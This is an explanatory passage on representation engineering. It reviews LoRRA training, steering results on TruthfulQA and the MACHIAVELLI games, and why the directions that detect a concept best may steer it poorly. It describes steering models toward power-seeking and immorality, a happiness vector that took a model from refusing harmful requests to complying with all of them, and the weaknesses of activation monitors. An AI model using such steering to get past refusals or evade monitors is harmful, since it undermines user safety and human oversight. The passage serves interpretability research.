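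LoRRA freezes the model's original weights and adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to its attention layers. The training examples are ordinary instructions and responses from Alpaca, a general instruction-tuning dataset. For each example, the researcher takes three activations from the original model at each token of the response: h under a neutral prompt, h⁺ under the experimental prompt and h⁻ under the reference prompt. The target for the adapted model is

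h + α(h⁺ − h⁻) + βv,

where v is an optional reading vector, and α and β set the weights of the two terms. Training reduces the distance between this target and the adapted model's own activation under the neutral prompt. If it works, the model processes ordinary requests somewhat as if it had received the experimental prompt.

In its honesty experiments, the group set α to 5, which puts the target far beyond where the prompt moves the activation. Suppose an activation scores 0 on some axis under the neutral prompt, 3 under a power-seeking prompt and −3 under a power-averse one. The contrast is 6, so the target is 5 × 6 = 30, ten times the shift the power-seeking prompt produces. The group trained for only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, so the adapted model may stop well short of the target.

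Zou and colleagues compared these methods on TruthfulQA, where they tried to make the model more honest. The table gives accuracy under standard scoring.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The reading vector achieved only 18% of the contrast vector's gain in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one, so good control with LoRRA is weak evidence that the corresponding reading vector would work as well.

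### The MACHIAVELLI games

Zou and colleagues then tested LoRRA on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from the 2023 work by Pan and colleagues that also supplied the power scenarios. A model plays games, choosing actions to pursue goals, and the benchmark scores its reward, power and immorality. Zou and colleagues trained each model towards power-seeking and immorality (positive control) or away from them (negative control), and averaged the scores over 30 test games.

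| Model | Control | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | Positive | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | Negative | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | Positive | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | Negative | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Every power and immorality score moved in the intended direction, but some hardly moved at all. Negative control lowered power by 5.8% in the smaller model and 5.2% in the larger one, and immorality by 6.7% and 4.3%. Positive control raised immorality by almost 10 points in the smaller model but power by only 1.8. In the larger model, it raised immorality by 1.0 and power by 0.1.

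The rewards make the results of negative control more convincing. The smaller model's reward stayed almost the same and the larger model's rose by 1.1, so neither model became less immoral simply by playing badly. Positive control reduced the smaller model's reward by about 14%, so generally worse play may explain part of the change in its other scores.

The group gives no error bars. If the change in the larger model's power score under negative control had a standard deviation of 15 across games, the average over 30 games would have a standard error of 2.7. The drop of 5.5 would then be about two standard errors, and a rise of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from zero. Both models' scores drop by similar amounts under negative control, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the evidence isn't fully independent if both played the same games.

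One pair of prompts produced all of these changes. The experimental prompt told the model to pretend it was playing a "power-seeking and immoral" character in a game, and the reference prompt asked for a "power-aversive and moral" one. So the scores can't show whether the group could control power-seeking and immorality separately. If the immoral part of the role made a model choose threats and theft, the model might have gained power as a result. A better design would add a moral character who seeks power, such as a reformer who runs for office, and an immoral one who doesn't, such as a petty thief.

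Zou and colleagues also don't report what happens if the model simply receives the moral prompt during the games. They had some reason to expect little from prompting, since asking for truthful answers hadn't raised accuracy on TruthfulQA. But *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) notes that in AxBench, prompting steered models better than any method based on their internal representations.

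### Whether the games tested the extracted vectors

The games probably didn't test the extracted vectors for power and immorality. In the appendix on honesty control, the group gives β = 0 and α = 5. With β at zero, the reading vector drops out of the target and training uses only contrast vectors. The group reports keeping the hyperparameters for the games consistent with the honesty experiments. If that includes β, the reading vectors were not used to train the models that played the games. This is an inference from two passages, and the actual settings may have differed.

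If the inference is correct, the extracted vectors could have tracked sentence length without changing the game scores. The results would still show that training on the contrast between two roles changes a model's choices in games, but not that the first principal component captured the part of the contrast responsible for the change.

The two are arguably closely related, because a function vector is the leading component of many such contrasts. If the contrasts for different inputs pointed in nearly the same direction, the reading vector would contain most of what LoRRA used. For honesty, the gap on TruthfulQA suggests that the reading vector captured only part of the useful effect, although the methods may also have differed in strength.

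A direct test would set α to zero, use the extracted power vector as v with β above zero, and train another model with a random vector of the same length. No such comparison exists for the games, but the group did use random vectors as a control in an experiment on well-known quotations that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had memorised. Without intervention, the model completed 89.3% of the quotations exactly. With random vectors it still completed at least 85.4%, while steering away from extracted memorisation vectors reduced the figure to 47.6% for one vector and 37.9% for another.

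Random controls matter because steering a model in almost any direction can change its output. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), seven ways of choosing a steering direction all changed the outputs, but none consistently improved success on held-out questions. One of the seven, an adapter trained with a reward, received higher rewards during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 held-out tasks.

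### The best detector may steer poorly

Even if researchers steered with the extracted power vector and failed, it might still be a good detector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied how the two uses differ by varying the direction gradually between a classifier and difference in means. Their formula is

w ∝ (W + λI)⁻¹m,

where m is the difference in means, W is the covariance within the two classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely. As λ grows, w approaches m. In the earlier example with m = (4, 3) and noise variances of 1 and 10, w lies about 4 degrees from the concept axis at λ = 0, 17 degrees at λ = 5.5 (the average variance) and 37 degrees when λ is very large.

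The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three open chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Pushing a model harder along a direction usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so the experiments compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

The best detectors, with λ near the average variance, had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for difference in means. But directions closer to difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, across ten layers in each model. For truthfulness, the direction at the average variance had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of difference in means. For sentiment, the best detectors at first steered about as well as difference in means, but when Sadeghi and Becker used the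 same texts for detection and steering, the direction at the average variance had only 22% to 54% of the effect of difference in means.

We can explain much of this by assuming, as an approximation, that the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along m. In the two-axis example, the classifier direction (4, 0.3) has a cosine of 0.84 with m, so a push along it has 84% of the effect of an equally long push along m. In the real models, the cosine for the direction at the average variance was between 0.25 and 0.46. That direction had smaller side effects, but they allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which wasn't enough to make up for the low cosine. The same reasoning fits the 2023 result for logistic regression.

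These findings weaken the argument that vectors which control a model are also better for reading it. A developer who chose a monitor for truthfulness or sentiment by its steering effect would have favoured a direction near difference in means. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 catches about 56% of positive texts while flagging 1% of negative ones, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 catches about 2% at the same false-positive rate. The full comparison covers only two concepts, and for truthfulness the experiments measured a change in the likelihood of answers, which needn't change the answer the model gives. Sadeghi and Becker cite the 2023 reading vector as a direction researchers use for both reading and control, but they didn't test the leading component.

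Difference in means doesn't always steer better, either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as a request for both plain text and a structured format. Difference in means separated the cases best, but adding it raised the main measure of steering only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes raised the same measure to 0.530.

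The distance between positive and negative activations doesn't reliably predict how well steering works. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), it explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success across 50 behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio did predict steerability, but it also accounts for variation within each class.

### Why the effect depends on the context

A vector can also steer well in one text and fail in another. Shafran and Geva (2026) analysed this in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measuring a concept's presence as q, the total probability of words associated with it. They showed that a small push changes q by approximately the product of three factors.

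Capacity is how much the push changes the model's predictions overall. Later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, with a median effective number between 23 and 47 out of several thousand dimensions in the four models studied. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's words can become more likely in a given context. It is defined as √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of those words, so it is 0.03 if power-related words have a total probability of 0.1%, and 0.4 if they have 20%. The same push could therefore have about 13 times the effect in the second context. Alignment is the correlation between the changes the push causes and the changes that would favour the concept's words.

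Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that the vector suppressed its own concept. A power vector might fail to change a story about a clerk at a bus stop because few power-related words fit there, and that failure would be weak evidence against the vector. Averaging game scores over many scenes would hide such differences between scenes.

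Shafran and Geva also brought detection and steering closer together by training probes only within the directions to which later layers respond strongly. The median steering effect improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction, as Braun and colleagues' prompt formats suggested. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts from the fact that some directions have no effect on later layers, at least for small pushes. Adding any of them to a steering vector leaves its effect on the output unchanged.

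Adding a component that later layers ignore can change what a vector detects, even though it doesn't change how the vector steers. If later layers ignore the middle entry of the power vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the first example, then (0.6, 1, 0.8) would steer in exactly the same way, and no steering experiment at this layer could tell the two apart. The original vector gives the general's activation (2, 5, 1) a score of 2.0 and gives (−1, 8, 0.5), from an uneventful sentence about the clerk, a score of −0.2. The altered vector scores them 7.0 and 7.8, which makes it a bad detector because it ranks the clerk's sentence above the general's.

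Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference in means with a first principal component for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, in two models. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on every trait. This seems to show that very different vectors can have similar effects. But for sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had similar effects despite pointing in largely opposite directions, which could mean that neither had much effect. The algebraic argument is more convincing than this comparison.

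A vector may also change a behaviour that it doesn't represent. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the model went from complying with 0% of harmful requests to complying with 100%. A researcher who measured only compliance might have concluded that the vector represented compliance. Similarly, a direction for caution or politeness could lower a model's power and immorality scores in a game without representing either concept.
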